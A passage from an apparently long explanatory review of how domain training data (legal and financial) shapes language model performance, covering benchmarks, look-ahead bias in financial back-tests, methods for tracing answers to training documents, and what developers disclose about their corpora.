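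Two versions of another internal test give better evidence of financial knowledge. When models only had to find the names in a text, BLOOM scored slightly higher than BloombergGPT (64.8 against 62.6). When they had to give the stock ticker of each company mentioned, BloombergGPT scored 64.8 and BLOOM 45.4. A financial corpus should help with this second task because a model usually has to recall the ticker from training, but OPT scored 58.8 on it without such a corpus.

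GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on every task except finding names in text, and its lead on calculation was 33 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the OpenAI models' larger size may be the reason. GPT-4 was also trained on human feedback, unlike BloombergGPT, and the public test questions could have been in GPT-4's training data.

The comparison shows that training on a large financial corpus is not enough for a model to outperform a stronger general one. It can't show that GPT-4 did well without training on financial text, because OpenAI didn't disclose the training data. US company filings are public, so, as with legal text, a large general model may have trained on more of them than a specialist model did.

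### Adding financial text in measured amounts

Small models allow better experiments. Since 2019, researchers have adapted BERT, a small text-labelling model, to finance in several versions, all called FinBERT. One version, fine-tuned for the task, scored 84 on the first test in the table, close to GPT-4's score.

In *FinBERT2*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2025) continued the pre-training of a general Chinese model on up to 32 billion tokens of analysts' reports, company announcements and financial news to measure how the amount of financial text affects performance. After fine-tuning, the average score on five labelling tasks was 91.0 with no added financial text, 91.9 with 7.3 billion tokens and 93.0 with all 32 billion. In a search test, the average share of relevant passages found rose from 62.1% with none to 65.9% with 16 billion tokens and 68.6% with 32 billion.

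The search gain was largest for company announcements, where the share of relevant announcements found in the first ten results rose from 32.5% to 56.6%. Much of this gain seems to come from the 14,000 words the team added to the model's list of tokens, including many financial terms and company names such as BYD. A version trained without these additions found 48.7% of the relevant announcements in its first twenty results, against 64.2% for the full version. As in many of the legal studies, the team did not train a control model on an equal amount of general text.

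FinBERT2 also beat three much larger general models by about ten points on the labelling tasks, but financial pre-training explains little of that lead. Nearly all of the lead came from one task, sorting market commentary into four grades of sentiment. FinBERT2 scored 92 on it and the large models about 50, but a general-purpose Chinese BERT fine-tuned on the same 1,280 examples as FinBERT2 scored 87. The grades followed analysts' conventions, under which 10% growth might be excellent in one industry and ordinary in another. On the other four tasks, FinBERT2 averaged 93.1 and the best large model, Qwen2-72B, averaged 91.9.

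For models that generate text, *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* reports a loss curve but no test scores. Its two small Llama models trained on 400 million tokens of US filings, and most of the fall in loss came in the first 200 to 250 million. The paper attributes this to filings being repetitive and therefore quick to learn. Loss could also have fallen early because Llama had already trained on many filings, but outsiders can't check this. The cleaning process kept mainly narrative prose, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well models read tables, which much financial work depends on.

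Okochi, Sim and Okada (2026), in *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs*, did measure task scores. They fine-tuned two open-weight models on 9.5 billion tokens of AI-written instructions and worked answers, mostly about Japanese finance. They gave the same fine-tuning to copies that had first had continued pre-training on Japanese financial web pages:

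| Japanese test | gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuning only | gpt-oss-20b, both stages | Qwen3-14B, fine-tuning only | Qwen3-14B, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in securities reports | 91.9 | 91.9 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| Securities analysis | 90.9 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 91.5 |
| Auditing | 43.7 | 45.5 | 48.0 | 48.6 |
| Financial planners' exam | 52.6 | 62.7 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| Securities sales exam | 68.8 | 68.2 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
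| Average | 69.6 | 72.5 | 70.7 | 71.8 |

The planners' exam accounts for about two-thirds of gpt-oss's average gain and nine-tenths of Qwen's, plausibly because it covers Japanese tax, pensions and insurance, which vary by country and may barely appear in a general corpus. Results on the Brazilian accountancy exam, where specialised copies also beat general ones, are consistent with this explanation. But Okochi and colleagues did not train a control model on other Japanese text. In a separate test of financial conversation, gpt-oss scored slightly lower with the extra pre-training (8.21 against 8.43 out of 10).

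### Calculation and document reading

Tickers, company names and pension rules are things a model can learn from financial text. Calculation seems to depend more on other training. Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, took three public models that other teams had made from Llama 3 8B by continued pre-training on finance, mathematics and Japanese. To merge them, the team worked out how far each specialist's parameters had moved from the original model's, scaled these changes and added them together. These are the averages over 18 financial tasks:

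| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 24.9 |
| Finance specialist | 35.9 |
| Mathematics specialist | 23.9 |
| Japanese specialist | 25.3 |
| Finance and mathematics merged | 38.9 |
| All three merged | 37.8 |

The mathematics model was no better than the original model at financial tasks, yet merging it with the finance model raised the score by three points, with large gains on problems that require calculation from documents. One problem was to calculate an investment item's change from −$46 million to a hypothetical $20 million the next year. The finance model took the wrong figure from the table and the mathematics model's response went off topic, but the merged model correctly answered $66 million. On another question, the mathematics model was right but the merged model was wrong. Ueda and colleagues also chose the merging weights by their results on the benchmark, which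 biases the comparison in favor of the merged models.

The finance specialist's 11-point lead is doubtful evidence that pre-training on financial text helps. The model's makers had mixed questions and answers into the pre-training documents, and Ueda and colleagues took the format of several tests from the same earlier work. Some of the lead may therefore come from training on that kind of question.

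Letting a model reason before it answers often helps more than continued pre-training does, even though it adds no financial text. In Li and colleagues' study, reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy on FinQA, a set of single questions about financial reports, from 69% to 78%. On the Japanese tests, it raised the average score of the standard Qwen3-14B by 4.5 points and that of gpt-oss-20b by 5.8, compared with the 1.1 and 2.9 points that Okochi and colleagues gained from financial pre-training.

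The effect was even larger in a test of proofreading. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 973 financial documents, mostly Chinese. Some errors, such as the date 30 February, could be spotted with general knowledge. Others required financial knowledge, such as a mix-up of two valuation ratios, and others required comparing the text with a table. Qwen3-8B scored 17.4 when it answered immediately and 40.0 when it reasoned first. Two models with extra financial training, Dianjin-R1-7B and Fin-R1, scored 15.8 and 3.2, while the older general model they were built from scored 9.9. Their financial training came after pre-training, so the result doesn't measure the value of pre-training on financial text, but it does show that a model trained for finance can do worse on a financial task than a general model.

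The most useful recent evidence on reading long documents comes from *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026). Spörer asked twenty models six questions about each of 495 annual reports from 22 countries, on topics such as revenue, cash flow and business segments. Every model received the same five passages from each report, picked by search software. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88.4% of questions correctly, and three open-weight models were also in the top five: Kimi K2.6 (83.5%), GLM 5 (82.0%) and Mistral 3 (81.3%).

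Kimi's score was just above the 82.8% that Spörer uses as the human baseline, but the models had an advantage because their scores leave out questions for which the search failed, whereas the human annotators had to find the information themselves. In addition, Claude Opus 4.6 graded most of the answers, including its own.

The twenty models relied mainly on the retrieved passages for their answers. Their overall accuracy was 77.9% when the passages contained enough information and 12.0% when they didn't. Models that remembered the companies' figures from training would have done much better without the right passage. Search problems accounted for 48.9% of all failures, so a buyer might gain more from better search software than from a different model.

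Spörer reasoned that a model trained on unusually many US filings should do especially well on US reports, but the ranking of models was broadly the same for US and foreign companies. This counts against the idea that the ranking reflects how many US filings each model trained on, though all twenty models could have trained on plenty of them. However, on one question, three Chinese models correctly read an Indian company's revenue from a table in crores (tens of millions), while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 failed. Spörer suggests that the Chinese models may have trained on more Asian documents, but one question is very weak evidence for that.

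Spörer left out models built for finance because he considered them unable to compete with large general ones. His benchmark therefore shows that general open-weight models can read annual reports well, but not whether extra financial pre-training would make them better at it.

### How look-ahead bias enters a back-test

Forecasting is different because financial text in the training data can raise a model's score without making it better at forecasting. Firms often judge a forecasting model with a back-test, a simulation of how its advice would have done in the past. Suppose that in late 2026 a fund shows a model a headline from the evening of 3 March 2021, "Furniture chain agrees to buy rival for $2 billion", and asks whether the news is good, bad or neutral for the chain's share price. The model answers "bad", so the simulation bets against the shares at the next morning's open. The shares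 fell 8% that day, so the simulation records an 8% profit.

A good analyst might have made the same call in 2021 because the price looked too high. But the model's corpus may include an article from 5 March about the fall, or one from 2023 about how badly the merger went. Even if the model can't reproduce either article, training on them could make "bad" a little more likely after the chain's name and the word "buy". Over thousands of headlines, this would produce a profit that the fund couldn't have earned at the time and won't earn in future, because no articles about future prices exist yet. A corpus with more market news contains more of these outcomes, so it can make this error worse.

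*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) tested directly whether a model remembers such outcomes. When asked for past economic and financial data, the model often gave the exact figures for dates before its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data are supposed to end. It recalled nothing for later dates. The tests covered economic indicators, news headlines, stock returns and companies' conference calls, and recall was patchy, with no clear pattern by date or type of data. CXO Advisory's *Unforgettable*, a summary for investors, identifies the model as GPT-4o, which has a cutoff of October 2023.

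Two common remedies failed. Telling the model to use only what people knew on a given date did not stop it from recalling later figures. Masking, which hides names and dates, didn't work either, because the model could reconstruct them from little context. In the example, "furniture", "rival" and "$2 billion" might be enough to identify the chain. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) is more positive about masking and cites earlier work in which it reduced leakage, but warns that it can damage the meaning of the text.

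Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that forecasting skill is "non-identified" for any period covered by the model's training data. A model could correctly answer "bad" to the furniture headline either by analysing it well or by remembering what happened, and a thousand more correct answers from the same period wouldn't show which. Failure to recall the share price doesn't rule out memory either, since the model may have learned more than a direct question reveals.

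### Models trained only up to a given date

A more reliable remedy is to train a model only on text that existed before the period being tested. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web pages collected by its cutoff. The team also had to write new instruction data, because existing sets often contain answers from recent models, which could leak later knowledge. The new data use only words from each year's own documents, plus simple connecting words.

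They then back-tested a trading strategy on 61,290 pairs of a company and a day's headlines between 2014 and 2024. The strategy bought shares in companies with good news and bet against those with bad news. In the clean version, they used the 2019 model to classify headlines from 2020, the 2020 model for those from 2021, and so on. In the biased version, they used the 2024 model for all of them. The Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by how much returns vary, was 3.20 in the clean version and 3.65 in the biased one.

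Yan and colleagues also estimated the effect with a regression on each share's return the next day:

$$r_{i,t+1} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta_1 s^f_{i,t} + \beta_2 (s^b_{i,t} - s^f_{i,t}) + \epsilon_{i,t+1}$$

$s^f$ is the date-limited model's answer and $s^b$ is the 2024 model's, scored 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. The terms $\alpha_i$ and $\delta_t$ allow for differences between companies and between days. If the date-limited model calls the furniture headline neutral and the 2024 model calls it bad, the difference $s^b - s^f$ is −1. $\beta_2$ is positive when shares tend to fall after such disagreements. The estimated premium was 26.4 basis points (about a quarter of a per cent) for a difference of one standard deviation between the answers.

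This figure probably overstates look-ahead bias. In the equation, $\beta_2$ is the weight on the 2024 model's answer when the other model's answer is held fixed. A second model with no knowledge of the future would also get a positive weight if it made different mistakes from the first. The change in the Sharpe ratio doesn't have this problem, but it may include a small effect of the difference in model quality, since the 2024 model scored slightly higher than the 2013 model on general tests (41.8 against 39.4).

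The size of the bias also depends on the application. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) predicted next-day returns from news with a date-limited model. Their Sharpe ratio was similar to that of leading unrestricted models, so they judged the bias modest. They used the language model only to turn news into numbers and trained a separate statistical model to make the predictions. This second model can make up for weaker language skills in the first.

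Date-limited models are still small. The largest in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) has 4 billion parameters and was trained on up to a trillion tokens. It performs nearly as well as ordinary models such as Gemma 3 4B in common sense and language comprehension. However, a fund that wants to use Kimi K3 has no date-limited version of that model to test.

### Back-tests of models with undisclosed data

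Yan and colleagues also ran Llama 2 7B on their headlines, and its Sharpe ratio was 4.01, higher than that of any of their own models. Llama 2 is larger and was trained on more text, but its training data also cover most of the test period. Without a version trained only on text from before that period, nobody can tell how much of its lead comes from interpreting the headlines better and how much from having already seen text from the period.

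*Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on econometric methods, formalizes the problem of undisclosed training data. Researchers seldom know exactly what a model was trained on, only that it meets some guarantee, such as using no text from after a certain date. A conclusion about the model's forecasts is then justified only if it would hold for every model that meets the guarantee. If the developer guarantees nothing about dates, those models include one trained on every outcome in the back-test, so a good result does not establish forecasting skill.

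Many open-weight models come with no such guarantee. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 has no publicly stated cutoff. *FinCutBench* (2026) tries to estimate cutoffs by finding the month when a model's knowledge of financial events starts to decline. For Qwen3.5-4B, released in March 2026, it found no significant decline between January 2023 and March 2026. The training data may extend almost to the release date, or the model may know too little about financial events for a decline to show.

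Even a published cutoff can be misleading. Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the end of the training data. Judged by the first date, a back-test on news from April 2025 would appear to fall after the training data, but the training data could already include the outcomes.

The search software can also leak later information. A fund's system that retrieves old earnings calls before the model answers may rank them with a second model, which has its own training data. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) points out that published search models for finance build on general models whose cutoffs are unknown. In the furniture example, such a system might favour the call in which managers discussed their debts, because its training text linked those debts to the later trouble. The main model would then get a hint even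 if its own corpus ended in 2020.

Open weights put a latest possible date on a model's training data. A downloaded file can't change, so a model released in March 2026 was not trained on prices from April 2026, whatever else its corpus contained. But few later prices are available for testing so far. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of years tested. After nine months it is about 1.15, so a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which many funds would be pleased with, can't be distinguished from luck. Distinguishing it would take about four years of new data, and a fund would probably have replaced the model by then.

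## Tracing answers to documents when the corpus is public

Finding a particular judgment or filing in a public corpus is much easier than working out whether that document led the model to give a particular answer.

### Legal and financial text in public corpora

Some public corpora list their legal sources separately. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an English corpus built from 22 sources, including a collection of US court opinions. These opinions total roughly 16 billion tokens, about half as many as Saul's extra legal training used, so even a general corpus from 2021 contained a lot of American case law.

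Later collections are larger. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) consists of openly licensed and public-domain text. This favours legal text because US government documents and court decisions are free of copyright. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), from two university centres for legal technology, applies stricter copyright rules and contains 132 million documents. *Pile of Law* (2022) contains only legal text.

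| Corpus | Size | Identifiable legal or financial text |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 825 GiB | Court opinions, 6.12% of the training mix; background sections of US patents, 3.65% |
| Common Pile | 7.6 TB | 40 million pages of US court decisions and a further 900,000 cases; federal regulations; patents; UK parliamentary debates |
| KL3M | 3 TB | Almost entirely government documents |
| Pile of Law | 256 GB | All legal, including 988,000 contracts from company filings (14 GB) |
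| Olmo 3 | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens | No separate source for either field |

Financial text is harder to find in these lists. Neither the Pile nor the Common Pile has a source devoted to finance, so their market news and company reports are scattered among the web pages. The categories also overlap, since a contract attached to a company filing is both legal and financial text.

When the list of sources doesn't help, researchers can run a subject classifier, like the ones Malaquias Junior and colleagues trained to find legal pages, on the whole corpus and count the tokens in each subject. For their *Olmix* experiments, Chen and colleagues used the WebOrganizer classifier to sort web pages into 24 topics. Outsiders could do the same for Olmo 3, because Ettinger and colleagues published the training mix and a smaller sample of 150 billion tokens.

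Small classification errors can badly distort a subject's measured share of a corpus when the subject is rare. Suppose 2% of a corpus is legal. If a classifier finds 90% of the legal text but also labels 2% of everything else as legal, the measured legal share will be 3.8%, and more than half of the text labelled legal won't be. A published share is therefore much more useful if someone has checked a sample of the labels by hand.

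### Searching for exact matches

Suppose someone asks a fully open model how long a person has to sue over a broken written contract in California. The model correctly answers that "the limit for breach of a written contract in California is four years". The most direct way to try to trace this answer is to search the corpus for the same words.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for Ai2's OLMo models. Its input is the model's answer, and it works in five steps:

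1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. To make this fast, the developers sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary.
2. It keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, preferring long matches and unusual words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match.
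4. It merges matches that overlap and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

The tool highlights the parts of the answer that match text in the training documents and shows those documents beside it. For one OLMo 2 model, it searches 3.2 billion documents, including the post-training data, in about four and a half seconds.

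For the California question, the tool might highlight "breach of a written contract in California is four years" and show a law firm's web page. That would prove that the training data contained those words, but not that the model learned the rule from that page or that the page is correct. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The documents may not be closely related to the topic either. When an expert rated their relevance from 0 to 3 in an earlier version of the tool, the top document averaged 1.90.

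A failed search for exact wording proves little, because a document may state the same rule in other words, such as "California gives you 4 years to sue." *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports this problem in computer code. Once the variables in a passage were renamed, OLMoTrace could match only short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. Changing the parties' names in a standard contract could have the same effect.

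Matches may also fall outside the part of the answer that matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgments and found that 86% of the matched tokens were in its reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. A decision is usually too short to contain many matched tokens, but so is "four years", the only part of the answer that the person asking needs.

### Counting how often a fact appears

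A second method is to count the documents that contain a fact and compare the count with the model's accuracy. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this for general-knowledge questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", their software counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, but more than 55% when around 10,000 did.

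People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. But they had the relevant text in front of them, so the comparison doesn't fully rule out a difference in difficulty.

The counts are rough because a document can mention both Dante and Florence without giving his birthplace. When the researchers checked 300 of the documents by hand, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

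In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied nanochat, a family of small models trained on a public corpus of 97 million web documents. For each question, they retrieved up to 100 documents by keyword search and kept those containing the answer. To reduce false matches, they then used another model to judge whether each remaining document answered the question. Of the questions taken from Google searches, 73.9% had a document containing the answer, and 66.2% still had one after this check.

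The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate on answers found in over 50 documents as on answers found in one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, answered fewer than 1% of the questions correctly, and the number of documents containing the answer made no clear difference. Giving the larger models the relevant passage raised their accuracy on the Google questions from 20–25% to about 50%. It also reduced the effect of the number of documents but didn't eliminate it.

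NanoKnow's method suits legal questions better than counting pairs of names does, because "four years" isn't a name, and a count of pages mentioning both it and California would wrongly include pages about four-year contracts there. Suppose the method found 60 documents stating California's four-year limit and three stating Wyoming's ten-year limit. One could then expect the model to do better on rules about as common as California's than on rules about as rare as Wyoming's. But the counts wouldn't explain any single answer, since the model could still get Wyoming's limit right and California's wrong.

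### Invented answers about court cases

Errors about American case law follow a similar pattern. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked four models about 5,000 randomly chosen cases from each level of the federal courts. On questions with a known answer, GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. Overall, the models were most accurate on Supreme Court cases, less so on appeals court cases and least on district court cases.

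The order varied from one question to another, though. These are the shares of false answers from GPT-4 when the prompt included three examples:

| Question about the case | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Which earlier case does it cite? | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |

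The first row exaggerates the difference in knowledge because the prompt included the case's citation, which reveals the level of court, and there is only one Supreme Court but 94 district courts. The last row shows the opposite pattern. Caution may partly explain this, since Dahl and colleagues didn't count refusals as false answers, though they report that refusals were rare. GPT-3.5 showed the expected pattern on the same question, giving false answers 64% of the time for the Supreme Court and 94% for district courts.

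The results by prominence fit the frequency explanation better. Dahl and colleagues measured how central each Supreme Court case was in the citation network between cases. For three of the four models, false answers fell sharply among the top 10% of cases. The models also did best on cases from the 1950s and 1960s and worst on the oldest and newest. Later judgments, textbooks and news articles often discuss famous cases, so the details of those cases should appear in many training documents. Recent cases have had less time to be written about.

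This evidence is still indirect, because the developers hadn't published their corpora, so nobody could count how often each case appeared in them. Citation counts are a reasonable substitute. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues found that facts common in one public corpus were usually common in others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a famous case is probably common in most large corpora. But the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential appeals court, and frequency doesn't obviously explain that.

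Guessing could also produce part of the pattern. The models named a few well-known justices as authors far too often. If those justices wrote a larger share of the famous opinions, a model that always guessed one of their names would do better on famous cases without knowing any more about them. A stronger test would be to ask a fully open model about the same cases and count the documents in its corpus that contain each answer.

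The models in Dahl and colleagues' study are old, but recalling citations is still difficult. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), no model scored above 7 out of 100 at retrieving or completing case citations from memory. The legal model SaulLM-54B also failed at this, although it was the best at spotting errors in citations it was given. Legal pre-training may therefore help a model recognise a wrong citation without enabling it to produce the right one.

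### Estimating a document's influence

A third method, the influence function, estimates how much a document changed the probability of an answer. The exact way to find out would be to retrain the model without the document, but repeating this for millions of documents is impossible. An influence function instead estimates how the model's parameters would shift if the document counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would affect the answer:

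$$I(d, a) = \nabla L(a)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(d)$$

$L(d)$ is the model's loss on the document and $L(a)$ is its loss on the answer. The gradient of each loss, written $\nabla L$, lists how quickly the loss changes with each parameter. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning to predict the document also makes the answer more likely, and the score is usually positive. The matrix $H$ corrects for how parameters interact. It is far too large to calculate for a modern model, so researchers approximate it.

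Tracing takes the model, an answer and a set of training documents, and ranks the documents. Even an approximate ranking of a whole corpus for one question takes about as much computation as pre-training the model.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) therefore scored a sample of 5 million documents. They studied two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and had access to Cohere's private training data. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 mathematical ones, such as what the slope of a line is.

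For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents included the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero. The documents that influenced the mathematical answers often showed how to solve the same type of problem, in code or equations, using different numbers. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others too, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

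If law works the same way, a model depends on documents that state California's time limit to recall it, but could draw on judgments about different disputes to work out when the limit began to run. Some of the skill might come from text outside law, since code was unusually influential for the mathematical questions. However, Ruis and colleagues tested only simple mathematics, and they acknowledge that their sample could have missed rare but highly influential documents.

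Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether such rankings pick out the right text. They trained small models with and without particular material, so they knew which sentences should matter, then compared three approximation methods. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and for models trained on Wikipedia the best result was 26%. With one method, two-thirds of the top sentences named only one half, such as Paris but not France. The rankings worked much better for some grammatical patterns, where up to 86% of the top ten were the expected sentences.

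Some of the irrelevant sentences ranked highly because of the method. About a fifth were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which scored well because the researchers' scaling favoured very short texts. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), keyword search, a simpler method, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

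For the California question, the top-ranked documents might include a page about the state's two-year limit for oral contracts. Its high rank would mean that training slightly more on the page would probably make "four years" more likely, perhaps because the page helps the model associate California contracts with deadlines. But the model might still have given the same answer without it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly predicted what happened when researchers changed the training data.

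### Why a matching document is not yet a cause

If 60 documents state California's time limit, a model retrained without one of them will almost certainly give the same answer. No single document was necessary, although any one of them might have been enough to teach the rule. Researchers have to remove all 60 and retrain the model to find out whether it depends on them.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues retrained a model of 4.8 billion parameters after removing documents from its corpus. They chose questions with different numbers of relevant documents and deleted all of those documents, about 30% of the corpus. The retrained model did much worse on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may account for a small part of the drop. This is good evidence that the documents as a group helped the model answer, though it doesn't identify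 which ones mattered.

Models can still learn a fact after the documents that most obviously state it are removed. *Rewriting History* (2025) removed text that mentioned both halves of a fact from recent batches of training data. The models learned fewer facts, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if they had always given the most common answer. Only removing every mention of the people or places involved stopped the learning completely. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) similarly found that a model still knew many facts in Persian after the sentences that mentioned both halves were removed.

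Sindlinger and colleagues measured an even smaller effect. Removing the relevant sentences from Wikipedia, including many that mentioned only half of a fact, reduced accuracy from 20.5% to 17.3% on 3,221 facts. The full model got 261 facts right that the filtered one missed, but the filtered model must have gotten roughly 160 right that the full one missed. The researchers trained each model only once, with the text in a different order, so chance probably explains some of the changes in both directions. If a single fact disappears after retraining, that is weak evidence that the original model learned it from the deleted text.

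A model can also reach the right answer from related facts. Most US states set a four-year limit for suing over contracts to sell goods, so a model that had never read California's rule for written contracts might still guess "four years". Removing the 60 documents would test whether the model needed them to answer this question, but not whether it needed legal text at all.

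## Reading what a developer discloses about training data

Outsiders can't search the training data behind Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4, so a prospective user has to rely on what the developers publish about it. They usually publish a technical report, which describes how they built and tested the model, and a model card, which is a shorter summary for users. Most of a technical report may cover hardware and model design, with only a paragraph or two on the training text. A statement in those paragraphs is useful to a law firm or a fund if it helps explain the model's scores or predict where it will fail.

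### Nine things to look for

1. The total number of training tokens. This shows only how much legal text there could be, not how much there was.
2. Named sources. A named collection of court opinions or company filings would show that the model trained on such documents at all, and which country they came from.
3. Shares by subject and language. These show whether domain text was common or rare in training. Language is also a rough guide to jurisdiction, although it can't separate American law from English or Indian law.
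4. Dates. The latest date for each source shows which statutes the model can't have learned from it, and when a financial back-test can safely begin. A date for pre-training isn't enough, because later stages may use newer text.
5. Filtering and the removal of duplicates. Either could remove what a lawyer or analyst needs the model to know, such as standard clauses or tables of figures.
6. Synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote. It may have given the model practice in the format of a legal exam, which is a rival explanation for a high score.
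7. Licensed data and user data. Licensed data could include law reports or market news that no public crawl contains. User data could include test questions that someone typed into the developer's service.
8. Overlap with tests. This shows whether the model could have memorised answers to LegalBench, for example, but only if the developer checked that particular test.
9. Whether earlier statements still apply. A detailed report on last year's model is evidence about this year's only if the developer states what stayed the same.

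### DeepSeek-V4 and Olmo 3 side by side

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two open-weight models, Flash and the larger Pro, and describes the content of their pre-training data in a single paragraph. DeepSeek (2026) adds a little more in its model card. Ettinger and colleagues spend many pages on the data for Olmo 3. The table compares the two accounts:

| What to look for | DeepSeek-V4 | Olmo 3 |
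|---|---|---|
| Total tokens in pre-training | 32 trillion (Flash), 33 trillion (Pro) | Up to 5.9 trillion |
| Named sources | None, only types such as web pages, code, mathematics and long documents | Six, with the tokens from each |
| Shares by subject | None | Shares by source; web pages and PDFs sorted into 24 topics |
| Shares by language | None, only "a larger corpus" of multilingual text | Web pages and PDFs filtered to keep only English |
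| Dates | None | A cutoff for most sources, from March 2023 to December 2024 |
| Filtering | Removes mass-produced and templated web text | Each step, usually with the amount removed |
| Synthetic data | Records of agents' work in mid-training, amount not given | Marked source by source in mid-training |
| Licensed or user data | Licensed data from unnamed providers; user input possible in later training | Public datasets and Ai2's own crawl of PDFs |
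| Overlap with tests | Not mentioned with the data | Test questions removed from mid-training data |
| Earlier statements | Builds on V3's data and "largely" keeps its processing | Names the parts reused from Olmo 2 |

DeepSeek fully answers only the first question. Flash was trained on more than five times as many tokens as Olmo 3, so it would have had at least as much legal text even if law's share of its corpus was only a fifth as large. But DeepSeek's description fits both a corpus with a huge archive of court judgments and one with hardly any. The long documents it favoured include scientific papers and technical reports, but it doesn't mention judgments, which are also long.

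The licensed data could come from a law publisher or have nothing to do with law. DeepSeek also discloses in its model card that its staff write or generate questions and answers for later training, and that a small portion may be based on what users typed, with identifying details removed. If a firm tests DeepSeek's online service with a private set of legal questions, those questions could in principle be used to train a later model. Running the downloaded model on the firm's own computers avoids this because it sends DeepSeek nothing.

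DeepSeek removes templated web text to avoid training on pages that software produced in bulk. Many leases and company notices also follow templates, but DeepSeek's description of the filter is too brief to show whether it removes them.

A reader can make a much better guess about such effects for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues looked for repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly eighty English words, within each of more than fifty parts of the web corpus. They deleted most of the repeats but kept at least one copy. A standard clause that appears on thousands of websites may therefore appear only a few dozen times in the cleaned corpus. Since models are more accurate on common facts than on rare ones, Olmo 3 may be less accurate on such a clause than its frequency on the web suggests.

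The filters for PDFs matter more for finance. The Olmo 3 team dropped PDFs in which tables made up more than 30% of the document or numbers made up more than 20%. Many financial statements would exceed one of these limits. An analyst considering Olmo 3 should therefore check early whether it can read a balance sheet, even if it does well on financial news.

The developers also scored web pages for quality with a classifier whose examples of good text were mostly instructions, chatbot conversations and plain-language answers from an online forum. Within each topic, the team discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of the text and repeated some of the best up to seven times. A page explaining a limitation period to tenants probably scored higher than the statute that sets it. Olmo 3 may therefore have learned more law from explanations than from primary sources, though nobody seems to have measured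 this.

If Olmo 3 did well on a multiple-choice bar exam, practice with the format during mid-training, rather than legal text, could explain part of the result. About 58% of the 100 billion mid-training tokens come from sources that the team marks as synthetic. The largest groups are mathematics, code, and questions with answers. One set of worked answers, 0.25% of the mix, covers law among many other subjects. Another 5.9% consists of forum posts that a model rewrote as multiple-choice questions in seven formats. In a small trial, adding this source raised the MMLU score by 3 points compared with extra training on web pages alone.

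Even Olmo 3 may have trained on facts later than its web pages, which end in December 2024. Qwen3, a model released in 2025, rewrote some of the mathematical text used in mid-training, and a newer model can introduce newer facts. The risk to a back-test is small here because mathematical text is unlikely to include share prices, but it would be serious if a newer model had rewritten financial news.

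### What "web, books and code" leaves out

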